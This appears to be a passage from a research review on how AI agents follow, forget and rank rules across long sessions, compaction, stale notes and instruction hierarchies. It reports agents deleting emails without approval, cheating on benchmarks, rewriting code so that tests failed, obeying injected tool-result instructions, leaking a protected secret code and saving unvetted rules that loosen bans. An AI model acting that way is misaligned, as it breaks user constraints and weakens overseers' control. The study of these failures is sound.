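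Other studies of long sessions disagree about when the decline happens. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, 82% of the chatbot's replies kept to a two-sentence limit early in a session, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. The chatbot broke its rules most when the task was most demanding, so the drop may have occurred because the later turns were harder. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real coding sessions to study whether models drift from their usual manner as assistants. Drift could already be present at the earliest point measured and then persist rather than grow gradually.

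Pressure from an agent's surroundings can affect whether it follows a rule more than time does. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studied coding agents whose system-prompt constraints conflicted with values such as security or privacy. The agents violated the constraints more often under adversarial pressure that appealed to those values. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect. An agent in a long session may therefore break a rule because it has met more reasons to break it, even if the rule's influence hasn't faded.

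### Repeating the instruction

If a rule weakens, the simplest remedy is to repeat it. Lavrenko (2026) tested this in *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive*, using seven models and 300 medical multiple-choice questions. The instruction was to answer in eight headed sections in a fixed order, including sections on the best alternative answer and what would change the conclusion. Lavrenko put it in the system prompt, before the question, after the question, or in more than one of these places.

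| Copies of the instruction | Where | Responses that passed all eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| One | System prompt | 88.8% |
| One | Before the question | 92.6% |
| One | After the question | 89.3% |
| Two | System prompt and after the question | 94.5% |
| Three | All three places | 93.2% |

On average, a second copy of the instruction raised the pass rate from 90.2% to 93.2%, removing about 30% of the remaining failures. A third copy added almost nothing. Putting a single copy last didn't reliably help, so the gain came from repetition and not just from position. But the share of correct answers stayed at 60.2%, and models became slightly more likely to commit to an answer too early, which violated the instruction. A person compared 30 pairs in which the second copy had turned a failure into a pass and found the two equally good in 20 of them.

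Lavrenko tested short prompts, so the results don't show whether repetition can undo the effect of a long context. The attention formula suggests it would help only a little. With 10,000 other tokens, a second copy of the ban would raise its combined weight from 1.5% to 2.9%. Repeating every rule would also double the length of the list, so repetition suits a few core directives best.

An instruction can also be repeated as a reminder during the session. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), models played a character in long simulated conversations. On one measure of the persona, scores fell by an average of 4.8 points between checkpoints without a reminder and by 0.6 points between those with one. The comparison is only descriptive, and the first decline came before any reminder, so position in the conversation could explain part of the difference. In *The Compliance Gap*, a single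 correction repaired the behaviour in all 30 sessions that received one under the default wording. But a correction comes after the failure, which is too late if the agent has already charged a real card.

### When a summary replaces the session

During a long session, compaction may replace the conversation with a summary. Any instruction the summary leaves out is no longer in the context, regardless of its position or wording.

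*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated a reported case in which an agent deleted a user's emails despite an order to confirm first. The paper's agent, which used the open model gpt-oss-120b, was asked to suggest emails to delete and told "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

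When the user's next message repeated the constraint, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have persisted because the summary could also change the apparent task. In one session, it turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional emails. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary not only predicts what the session will need but is also a new text, and so can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

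Wang and colleagues then planted 15 constraints in long conversations and records of agents' work. The summarising methods they tested kept only 17% on average. The methods kept a constraint more often when it came late in the session, when the user repeated it, or when the user called it important. With one method, adding "This is an important constraint" raised the share kept from 24% to 38%. Most of these tests used small or open models, and many of the long conversations were made by joining separate ones on similar topics.

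Stronger models in more realistic conditions did better, but they still lost rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program to rebuild and three rules against cheating. Although the request for a summary asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.5 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The study couldn't show that the missing rules caused cheating, because agents had begun to cheat before the first summary.

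They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of users' constraints. The summaries omitted what users wanted built only 6% of the time, but they omitted instructions about how to work 36% of the time and orders to leave something alone 37% of the time. The ban on charging real cards is the kind of order that summaries often lose. An agent can work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but those files rarely state what it was forbidden to do.

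Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each constraint from the user's messages into a separate list and add that list after the summary. More than 90% of constraints then survived, and compliance in their tests rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

Claude Code reloads saved rules after compaction, which gives them similar protection, but a ban that the developer states only in conversation may be lost if the summary omits it. Rules tied to particular files aren't reloaded immediately, so Anthropic advises moving any that must persist to the project's main `CLAUDE.md` or removing the file condition.

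## Rules that contradict each other or the facts

A rule that is still in the agent's context can be impossible to follow because another rule forbids what it requires. It can also be wrong because the facts have changed since the agent saved it. The table gives an example of each kind of conflict, mostly from the ticket agent's list.

| Kind of conflict | Example | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
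| Direct contradiction | "Give times on the 24-hour clock" and "Write times with a.m. or p.m." | Whenever the agent writes a time |
| Clash in some situations | "Change only what the user asked you to change" and "Return code that runs" | When the user's own code contains an error |
| General rule and exception | "Run only the tests for the folder you changed" and "Run the full test suite before every release" | On release day |
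| Two rules that one output cannot satisfy | "Keep reports under 150 words" and "List every changed file" | After a change to sixty files |
| Stale rule and present facts | "Run only the tests for the folder you changed", when the full suite now takes two minutes | From the day the theatre buys a faster machine |

The second example comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) point out that a user might ask a model only to add comments to code that contains an error. The model must then either leave the error or fix something the user didn't ask it to change.

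Each kind needs a different repair. The developer can settle a direct contradiction by deleting one rule. An exception requires narrowing the general rule, as the Microsoft team did to resolve its clash over closing connections. For the report, the developer has to decide which requirement matters more, or let the agent put the file list somewhere else. A stale rule is the hardest to spot by reading the list of rules, because the evidence against it isn't in that list.

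*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) describes a case from Claude Code's February 2026 system prompt. One part told the model to "ALWAYS use" its to-do-list tool, while the instructions for committing code told it to "NEVER use" the tool. Mason classes this as a direct contradiction, although a model could sensibly treat the ban as an exception. No error appears whichever instruction the model follows, so the developer may never learn of the conflict. Some contradictions have little effect. McMillan detected no loss of compliance when a general style preference opposed a specific rule.

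### How the number of possible conflicts grows

A list of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The ticket agent's ten rules make 45 pairs, and the 39 rules in the median instruction file make 741. The long files in Chakrabarti's pruning test averaged 111 rules, which make 6,105 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, a reviewer would need about two hours to check the median file and 17 hours to check a file with 111 rules.

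Checking every pair of rules would still miss some conflicts. One of the ticket agent's rules forbids it to email ticket holders without approval, and another forbids it to interrupt the developer with questions. When the theatre cancels a show, the agent can obey both by sending nothing. Suppose it then saves a third rule, "Tell ticket holders about a cancellation within an hour." Any two of the three rules are compatible, but if nobody offers approval unprompted, the agent can't follow all three.

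*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) calls a group of claims a minimal unsatisfiable subset if the group is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one member is removed. A set of 39 rules contains 9,139 possible groups of three, and a set of 111 contains 221,815.

Reviewers can skip most pairs of rules, since a rule about clock formats is unlikely to conflict with one about seat maps. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it required or prohibited something. Comparing only related blocks reduced about 15,680 possible checks to between 100 and 200. The review found four direct contradictions and 13 cases where the prompt repeated a rule in slightly different words. The repeated rules were still compatible, but an editor who changed one copy and missed another could easily create a conflict.

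### Automatic detection and its error rates

Xie and colleagues split the Model Spec into 405 rules, which form more than 80,000 possible pairs. Their program grouped related rules into 32 sets, and Claude Opus 5 looked for conflicts within each set. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied, show that no response could satisfy both, and explain why nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. Two people then reviewed every report. The researchers compared this method with simpler ones that used the same model.

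| Method | Conflicts reported | Conflicts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one prompt | 16 | 0 |
| Whole document given to a coding agent | 9 | 0 |
| Rules grouped by section, with evidence required | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic, without required evidence | 221 | 3 |
| Rules grouped by topic, with evidence required | 13 | 5 |

Even the best method produced more false alarms than real conflicts, but a person can review its 13 reports quickly. The simpler methods raised many of their false alarms because they overlooked an exception or example elsewhere in the document. No one knows how many conflicts all of the methods missed. The best method compares only pairs of rules with equal authority, so it would miss the three-rule email problem.

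People wrote the Model Spec carefully and included explanations and examples. An agent's notes usually have less context, so the error rates may not carry over. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) tested memory systems more directly by planting 50 errors in medical guidelines on high blood pressure. Six existing systems detected 2% to 14% of them as they saved the text. The paper's own system detected 64% to 69%, depending on the type of error. About 60% of its misses were logical contradictions between entries too far apart in its network of linked memories. A system like this could miss a contradiction between a note about releases and one about the test machine for the same reason.

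Some systems try to resolve conflicts among lessons that agents wrote. In *Hippo* (2026), a model compares each new lesson with the existing ones, merges duplicates and removes conflicting guidance. *Hippo* reports that other methods improved at first as their memories grew but later did worse than an agent with no memory. Conflicting lessons may have contributed to this decline, but lessons that were wrong from the start may have too, so the decline doesn't measure the harm from contradictions.

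### When the facts change without mentioning the rule

The change that makes a rule stale often seems unrelated to it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant about cycling to work and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user never takes back the earlier statement, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. The theatre's new machine affects the testing rule in the same indirect way.

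Chao and colleagues wrote 400 such scenarios and tested models on each with three questions. One was whether the old fact still held, another wrongly assumed that it did, and the third was a request for help that depended on the new fact. The best model in their May 2026 evaluation answered 55.2% correctly. The conversations were artificial and concerned facts about users, but the results show how hard it can be for a model to connect a new fact with an old note.

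### When an instruction file disagrees with the code

In a coding project, the agent can often see the present facts by opening the code. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026), Xu and Wu tested whether agents use those facts. They used 40 small Python projects whose instruction files required one convention while all the existing code used another. For example, a file might require `print` for status messages when the code used `logging`. The agent had to add a feature that involved four or five such choices. Each kind of conflict occurred in both directions across the projects, so a model's general preference for `logging` couldn't explain the result.

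Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each worked on every project four times, for 320 runs in all. In half the runs, the user's personal instruction file contained one extra sentence, an instruction to follow "the conventions used in the existing code" wherever code and documentation conflicted and to report each conflict.

Without that sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the stale file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

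| Result | Claude Code without the sentence | Claude Code with it | Codex without the sentence | Codex with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

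In the 79 runs where Claude Code reported a conflict, 86.2% of its choices still followed the file. Codex did more damage, removing a median of 198 lines in the 20 runs where it rewrote existing code. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' choices to how they receive the two sources. The file comes as an instruction, while the code comes as tool output, which developers train models to rank below instructions. By their account, the extra sentence works because it makes following the code an instruction too.

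When the file and the code disagree, either one may be out of date. If a team has just decided to replace `print` with `logging`, the file will be right and most of the code will be out of date. The team would then want Claude Code to follow the explicit instruction and report the mismatch, as it did. Xu and Wu always treated the code as current, so they didn't measure how often their sentence would make agents copy habits that a team was trying to end. This may not be rare, since Ghimire and Damian found that existing code already broke some structural rules on the day people wrote them.

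The file should also take precedence when a rule doesn't describe the code, as in Xu and Wu's example of running tests before a commit. The ticket agent's ban on charging real cards is the clearest case. If an old script in the project charges one, the agent shouldn't treat the script as evidence that the ban has expired. A safer version of the sentence, which no one has tested, would apply only to things like naming and formatting, and would exempt both prohibitions and any conventions that the team has marked as new.

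The experimenters wrote all these rules and switched off Claude Code's automatic notes. A stale note may have a similar effect, since Claude Code also loads the index of those notes at the start of a session, but the study didn't test this.

### What a stale line costs

Following a stale rule can be worse than having no rule. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written standard and existing code to learn from. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents always chose the better practice when the standard agreed with the code, chose it 33% of the time with no standard, and never chose it when the standard required the worse practice.

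Mehtiyev and colleagues' own study, from November 2026, examines real stale lines in three active projects. One line gave a test command, one a procedure for adding a component, and one the location of a file. Each named a location that was correct until someone moved the code. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, running in Claude Code, fixed 22 small bugs with the line left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs.

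| Line | Used the old path when stale | When corrected | When removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 runs | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| File location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The file location had no effect because no task required that file. The other two lines sent agents to places that no longer existed, but agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whether the line was stale or corrected. The clearest difference was on the test command, where Sonnet 5.5 made 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and they couldn't detect an overall difference in the other cases. Two extra calls are a small increase, but they may recur in every later session that uses the line.

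A stale command can also hide a failed check. Agents often passed the test output through another command to shorten it, and the shell then reported success even though no tests had run. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the finished fix tested nothing.

The agents found the right location in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, typically within two tool calls. Only 21 of the 133 final replies mentioned the mismatch, and none suggested correcting the instruction file. No agent edited the file in any of the 732 runs. The tasks asked only for bug fixes, so leaving the file alone was reasonable, but the next agent would run into the same problem.

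Sonnet usually mentioned the bad test path if it found it while checking its own fix, but never if it found it earlier, while reproducing the bug. In Xu and Wu's study, by contrast, Claude Code reported a conflict over conventions in 79 of 80 runs. The difference may be that an agent can work around a missing folder, whereas a conflict over conventions affects the code it delivers. A maintainer can't rely on the agent to report every stale line, but an ordinary script can at least check whether the paths in a file exist.

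Correcting a line worked better than deleting it. Without the procedure, some agents guessed the old folder from the layout of the code. Without the test command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests, so it made as many calls as it did with the stale command.

### Checking only a few inherited constraints

An agent may have many notes but time to check only a few. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies which ones it chooses. In the August 2026 experiment, an agent receives six one-line memories about running a business, each linked to the record it came from. The agent can open two of the records before making a decision.

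One memory contains a report that a targeted discount led to a loss of customers, and a rule against using it again. In some runs, a newer record has withdrawn the rule, but the memory remains unchanged. The agent can see the correction by opening the linked record. The agent then learns that a competitor has cut its prices, which makes the discount tempting, and chooses one of five actions.

Six Claude and GPT-5.6 models opened the record behind the ban in 20.1% of runs. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the ban in that memory with neutral text, the models opened the same record in 66.9% of runs. The models seem to have treated the ban as settled, though the experiment doesn't establish why they checked the record less often.

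When the ban was out of date, agents still followed it in 116 of 150 runs, almost entirely because of what they chose to check. All 32 agents that opened the critical record made the decision that fitted the correction, compared with two of the 118 that didn't open it. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks to show every agent that record, the number of decisions that fitted the correction rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

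More checks also helped. In a later version of the experiment, agents chose the critical record 17.0% of the time with two checks and 88.7% with four. Adding the date of the latest record to each memory made no clear difference with two checks. But adding one sentence that told agents to prioritize memories that limited one of the available actions raised the number of up-to-date decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150.

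That sentence was used under favourable conditions. Only three of the six memories stated limits, so an agent choosing two of those three at random would pick the outdated one two-thirds of the time. The outdated ban also applied to the most tempting action. The same advice would narrow the choice much less in a list of fifty prohibitions.

Nakayashiki wrote the memories, and the stale one was always a ban that no longer applied, so following it meant missing a good option. A stale permission could be more dangerous. For example, the ticket agent might still have a note that a payment account is only for testing after the theatre has connected that account to real cards. The agent should probably check such a note before relying on it, even if it can leave an old prohibition unchecked.

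### Notes that the agents wrote themselves

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested outdated notes that agents had written themselves. Six models first completed a task with a calendar, task list or mail service. The service then changed without warning. For example, the calendar's field for participants changed from `attendees` to `guests`. The calendar still accepted requests that used the old name, but it saved the event without participants.

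In one version, the agent wrote a memory file after the first task and read it in a new session. Between 60% and 73% of these files recorded the old field or value. The success rate was 27 percentage points lower than when the service hadn't changed. Recording the service's version number in the file reduced the loss only to 20 points, while putting the current documentation next to the file reduced it to 10. These notes were closer to facts about tools than to rules of conduct, but the agent wrote them itself and they were correct at the time.

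The other remedies were tested in runs where the earlier task stayed in the conversation. Without help, agents succeeded 46% of the time when the documentation was complete. An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation lowered this to 29%, but the same instruction beside the request raised it to 99%. When the documentation didn't explain the change, even the instruction beside the request had almost no effect. In that case, telling agents to inspect the saved result raised success from 23% to 69%, but it more than tripled the number of model calls.

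Xu and Wu had success with one sentence in a user's instruction file, but their agents had usually read the code already and needed to know which source to follow. In *Experience Rot*, the agents thought they knew how to use the tool and didn't look for a second source.

When Xu and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier work with a handwritten history that included a check of the result, success after the change rose from 46% to 88%. The agents copied the check along with the outdated request. A test with tidy, handwritten histories could therefore make agents look much better at noticing change than they are.

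A self-written rule can also be wrong from the start. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, ran ACE with Qwen3.8-27B on AppWorld. The model wrote a rule that it should always give a non-empty answer when finishing a task, although many tasks required no answer. With this and similar rules in its prompt, it wrongly gave an answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. ACE's reviewer, which had seen only whether each task passed or failed, labelled the rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. When ACE could see which tests had failed, it didn't write such a rule.

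Removing a false note can improve an agent's performance. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent's memory file included the mistaken belief that it had to throw blocks, rather than place them, to build a tower. After the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built taller towers.

An agent could also save a way to check whether a rule still applies. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents write rules for simulated environments and record the assumptions behind them. A program checks those assumptions at every step. If observations contradict an assumption at least three times, and more often than they confirm it, the program skips the rules that depend on it until the episode ends. The ticket agent could attach "the full suite takes more than thirty minutes" to its testing rule, and the harness could time each full run before a release. After three two-minute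 runs, the rule would lapse, even if no one remembered the old machine.

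## Which rule wins when rules conflict

When a show is cancelled, the ticket agent's approval rule can conflict with its rule not to interrupt the developer. A new employee in that position would probably consider who gave each order. The approval rule came from the developer and the agent wrote the other itself, so the agent should interrupt the developer. AI companies train their models to settle conflicts in a similar way, using an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions by priority.

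### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, gave the idea its current form. It ranked the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text returned by tools, partly to resist attacks. A web page might contain a line telling the agent to forward its user's email, and a model that treats all text in its context alike may follow it. Ranking tool text lowest gives the model a reason to ignore the line.

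OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has six levels in its October 2025 version, which the company has since revised:

1. Root: fixed rules that no message can override.
2. System: rules from OpenAI, including those in system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that the model can drop if the context implies it should.
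6. No authority: tool output, quoted text and the model's own messages.

An instruction normally has the same level of authority as the message that contains it. The agent should not follow it if it conflicts with a higher-level instruction, if a later message at the same level contradicts it, or if it looks like a mistake. Text with no authority of its own counts only as information unless a higher-level instruction gives it authority, as when a user asks the agent to follow the steps on a web page.

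This describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models don't yet fully match it.

### Training a model to apply the ranking

Models learn which instructions take priority from examples of conflicting instructions. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built a set of 7,192 prompts, each pairing a user request with a system prompt that sets a requirement a program can check. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half the requests so that they conflicted with the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt required at least eight highlighted sections. The user originally asked for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal, and the rewritten request also asked for no special formatting.

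During training, the model reasons about how the two instructions relate, then answers. It earns a reward if the answer passes the check, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Zheng and colleagues also tried a short prompt, without training, telling the model to think about the relationship and give the system prompt priority. The table gives scores on IHEval, a separate benchmark of instruction conflicts.

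| Model | Kind of prompt | No hint | Hint | Hint and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Conflicting | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Compatible | 88.5% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Conflicting | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Compatible | 93.6% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

The smaller model needed the training, but the larger one got nearly all its gain from the hint. Neither did worse when the instructions were compatible, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore users. On a separate safety test, the trained models helped slightly less often with harmless requests, which Zheng and colleagues call a minor loss.

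### Where saved rules stand

Saved memory isn't one of the six levels of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI describes memory and custom instructions as product features that surround the model, and says the Model Spec covers the model rather than the whole product. If a saved note takes on the authority of the message it appears in, its authority depends on which message the software puts it in. The same note would have a developer's authority in a developer message and none in a tool result.

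According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads an organisation's central instruction file first, then the user's personal file, then the project's. It joins the files together without letting one override another. Where Anthropic does mention priority, it treats the sources as equal; general rule files in a project's rules folder load with "the same priority" as the project's `CLAUDE.md`. If a personal rule conflicts with a project rule, Claude may follow either one.

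Anthropic doesn't state whether Claude's self-written notes or `CLAUDE.md` files take precedence. Claude is supposed to leave out of its notes anything those files already cover, which prevents duplicates but not contradictions. To give an instruction the same standing as the system prompt, a developer has to add it to that prompt through a separate option when starting Claude Code.

### How a note gains authority

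Suppose the ticket agent sends a test message through the theatre's mail service, and the service replies, "Mailings to fewer than 500 addresses need no approval." Here "approval" refers to the service's own spam review. The agent thinks this will be useful and saves it as "Emails to fewer than 500 ticket holders need no approval." The table shows where the text falls in OpenAI's ranking at each step, assuming the harness loads saved notes as part of a user message.

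| Step | Form of the text | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| The mail service replies | Tool result | None |
| The agent writes the note | The model's own output | None |
| The harness saves the note | File on disk | Outside the context |
| A new session loads the note | Part of a user message | User |

Nobody with authority approved this rule, yet it now has the same priority as a request the developer types. It has also lost the context that explained what "approval" meant. When the theatre cancels a show that 300 people have tickets for, the agent reads a ban on unapproved email, followed by what looks like a sensible exception.

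Even within one memory system, how a note gets back into the context could affect how much weight Claude gives it. If Claude treats a topic file as tool output because it opened the file with a tool, it could give more weight to the one-line summary in the index than to the file's longer explanation.

OpenAI says its models should not let their own earlier messages change how they interpret higher-priority instructions, and should ask before doing anything consequential if it is unclear where an instruction came from. Both safeguards depend on the model recognising that a note is its own or that its origin is doubtful, and a note that appears as a plain sentence among other instructions gives no sign of either.

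A note based on a user's correction has a better claim to authority because a person prompted it, but the model still chose the words. If the developer said "Don't ask me about fonts" and the agent saved "Do not interrupt the developer with questions", the reloaded rule has the developer's authority behind it even though the developer only ruled out questions about fonts.

Xu and Wu's stale-file experiment suggests that this difference in rank matters in practice, since their agents usually followed an instruction file over contradictory code they had read through a tool. The experimenters wrote that file, so the result is only indirect evidence about notes that agents write themselves. One precaution is to save each rule's origin with it, for example "From the mail service's reply; no person has confirmed this."

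### Choosing between rules of equal rank

Ranking rules by source can't settle a conflict between two lines of the same file, because both arrive in the same message and so have the same level. In the ticket agent's `CLAUDE.md`, the ban on charging real cards ranks no higher than the rule about running tests before a release. OpenAI's preference for the later message doesn't help either, because there is only one message. Anthropic warns that if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

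Legal systems have the same problem with statutes, and lawyers traditionally use three tie-breakers. A rule from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. Suppose the ticket agent is about to release a change to the wording on printed tickets, and its list contains these rules:

| Rule | Author | Saved | Applies to | Tie-breaker that favours it |
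|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the full test suite before every release | Developer | January | Every release | Higher source |
| Before releasing a change to wording alone, run only the spelling check | Agent | February | Releases that change only wording | Narrower scope |
| Run only the tests for the folder you changed | Agent | March | Every change | Later date |

Each tie-breaker leads to a different action. Preferring the higher source means running everything, which is cautious but may waste forty minutes. This preference would also have stopped the mail-service note from loosening the developer's ban. But it doesn't settle conflicts between two of the agent's own notes, and it keeps an outdated developer order in force no matter how many later lessons contradict it.

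Preferring the rule with the later date works well when someone has changed their mind, but it also means one hasty note can override an old safety limit. The date also may not show when the rule was made. Claude Code records when the model last wrote a note, so if the model corrects a spelling mistake in an old note, that note becomes the newest.

Letting the narrower rule win matches how people usually read exceptions. The Microsoft team did this when it exempted one kind of web connection from its rule about closing resources. This works only if one rule covers only cases that the other also covers. "Before every release" and "after a change to the seating plan" overlap, but neither contains the other. It could also let a specific enough note override any ban, and the mail-service note would win on both scope and date.

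The tie-breakers therefore need their own order. Lawyers have a maxim that a later general law doesn't repeal an earlier specific one. By that maxim, the agent's February rule would prevail over its March rule. For a list that an agent can edit, comparing source first, then scope, then date is probably safest, because only ranking by source protects core directives from the agent's own notes. OpenAI's scheme compares source and then date. Either order requires a record of who wrote each rule and when, which a bare list doesn't contain.

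### Giving every rule a number

Someone could also rank the rules in the list itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a ranking in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*. They tagged each instruction with a number and told the model that the lower number wins when instructions conflict. In a second format, the tags held scores and the higher score won, so a developer could insert a rule between two old ones without renumbering the rest.

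The benchmark has 853 tasks, and all the conflicts occur within a single message. In the 427 programming tasks, each prompt contains 12 style rules with up to 12 priority levels. Three of the rules might require indentation with two spaces, four spaces and tabs, respectively, and the model should follow only the highest-ranked one. On average, six of the 12 rules prevail, and the model has to follow all six and write code that works. The other 426 tasks add conflicts, with up to seven priority levels, to prompts from 46 real-world agents.

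The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. The researchers estimate from human checks of the benchmark that a score of at least about 80% is attainable.

These figures count a task as passed only if the model followed every prevailing rule, so they are lower than per-rule compliance would be. At its highest tested reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the programming tasks. With six prevailing rules and independent failures, a model could reach that figure by following each rule about 92% of the time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 15.5%, so working through the ranks before answering made a large difference.

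Zhang and colleagues found that models' accuracy on programming prompts fell as the hierarchy of rules grew. They compared prompts with six levels and no conflicts, eight levels and four conflicts, and 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts, while keeping the number of prevailing rules the same. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points (Qwen3.5-9B) to 24.1 points (Claude Sonnet 4.6) between the easiest and hardest versions. The total number of rules rose along with the levels and conflicts, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Having to disregard more rules may do as much harm as having more levels.

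The form of the numbers also affected the results, although it shouldn't have. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did about eight points worse with scores than with ranks. Small changes to the scores that kept the same order changed GPT-5.4's result on 16.4% of the tasks, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

Researchers and models wrote these rules, and a program assigned their ranks at random. The ticket agent's list would be easier in one way, because a model can probably tell without a number that a ban on charging real cards matters more than a rule about decimal places. But it would also be harder, because someone has to choose the ranks. Zhang and colleagues expect the harness to derive the ranks from each instruction's source. If the agent ranked its own notes, it might put its latest lesson at the top.

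### Noticing, ranking and acting

Even the ordinary ranking, with a few levels and separate messages, gives uneven results. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, which included user requests that the system prompt prohibited and conflicting instructions inside tool results.

| Model | Kept to the system prompt over the user | Resisted instructions in tool results |
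|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The last column is especially relevant to self-written rules because an agent that follows an instruction in a tool result once, despite the ranking, could save it in a note and reread it in every later session.

Results also varied with the kind of rule. Models resisted tool text meant to extract private information 80.3% of the time, but resisted text meant to change the language or layout of the answer only 49.8% of the time. They complied with the system prompt 89.5% of the time when it banned one tool and 53.2% when it banned every tool.

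These scores don't show why a model obeyed the wrong instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, June 2026) divides the failures into three kinds. If the ticket agent emailed its audience without approval, it might never mention the approval rule in its reasoning. It might mention the rule but wrongly conclude that the mail-service note overrides it. Or it might conclude that it needs approval and send the email anyway.

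Kariyappa and Suh tested prompts in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. A program checked each answer, and a language model read the reasoning behind each failure to find the first mistake. Written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer, so the diagnosis is approximate.

Failures generally became more common as more text separated the two instructions, but the cause depended on the model and the task. When Qwen3.6-35B failed on rules about format and wording with nothing between the instructions, it had mostly misjudged which one ranked higher. With more text in between, it increasingly failed to mention the system prompt's rule. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety tasks, it had usually made the correct decision but did not act on it. In one safety example, a system prompt prohibited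 a model from revealing a secret code, and a user asked for the system prompt as pseudocode. The model's reasoning included the ban, but its answer revealed the secret code.

A model can also recognise a conflict when asked about it and still overlook it while working. In a small test with Gemma 4 31B, the system prompt required English and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7% of cases when one exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. It almost always answered correctly when asked directly whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, even after eight exchanges.

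### Reminders, checks and needless refusals

A firmer prompt helps many models resist conflicting instructions. McCauley and colleagues found that when they strengthened a system prompt's rule, partly by adding an order to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when users directly asked the model to break it. A detailed warning raised average resistance to instructions in tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%.

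An agent could often pass these tests by refusing, because McCauley and colleagues didn't generally require it to finish the user's task. They checked ordinary competence with separate prompts that contained no conflicts, and models succeeded on more than 96% of them.

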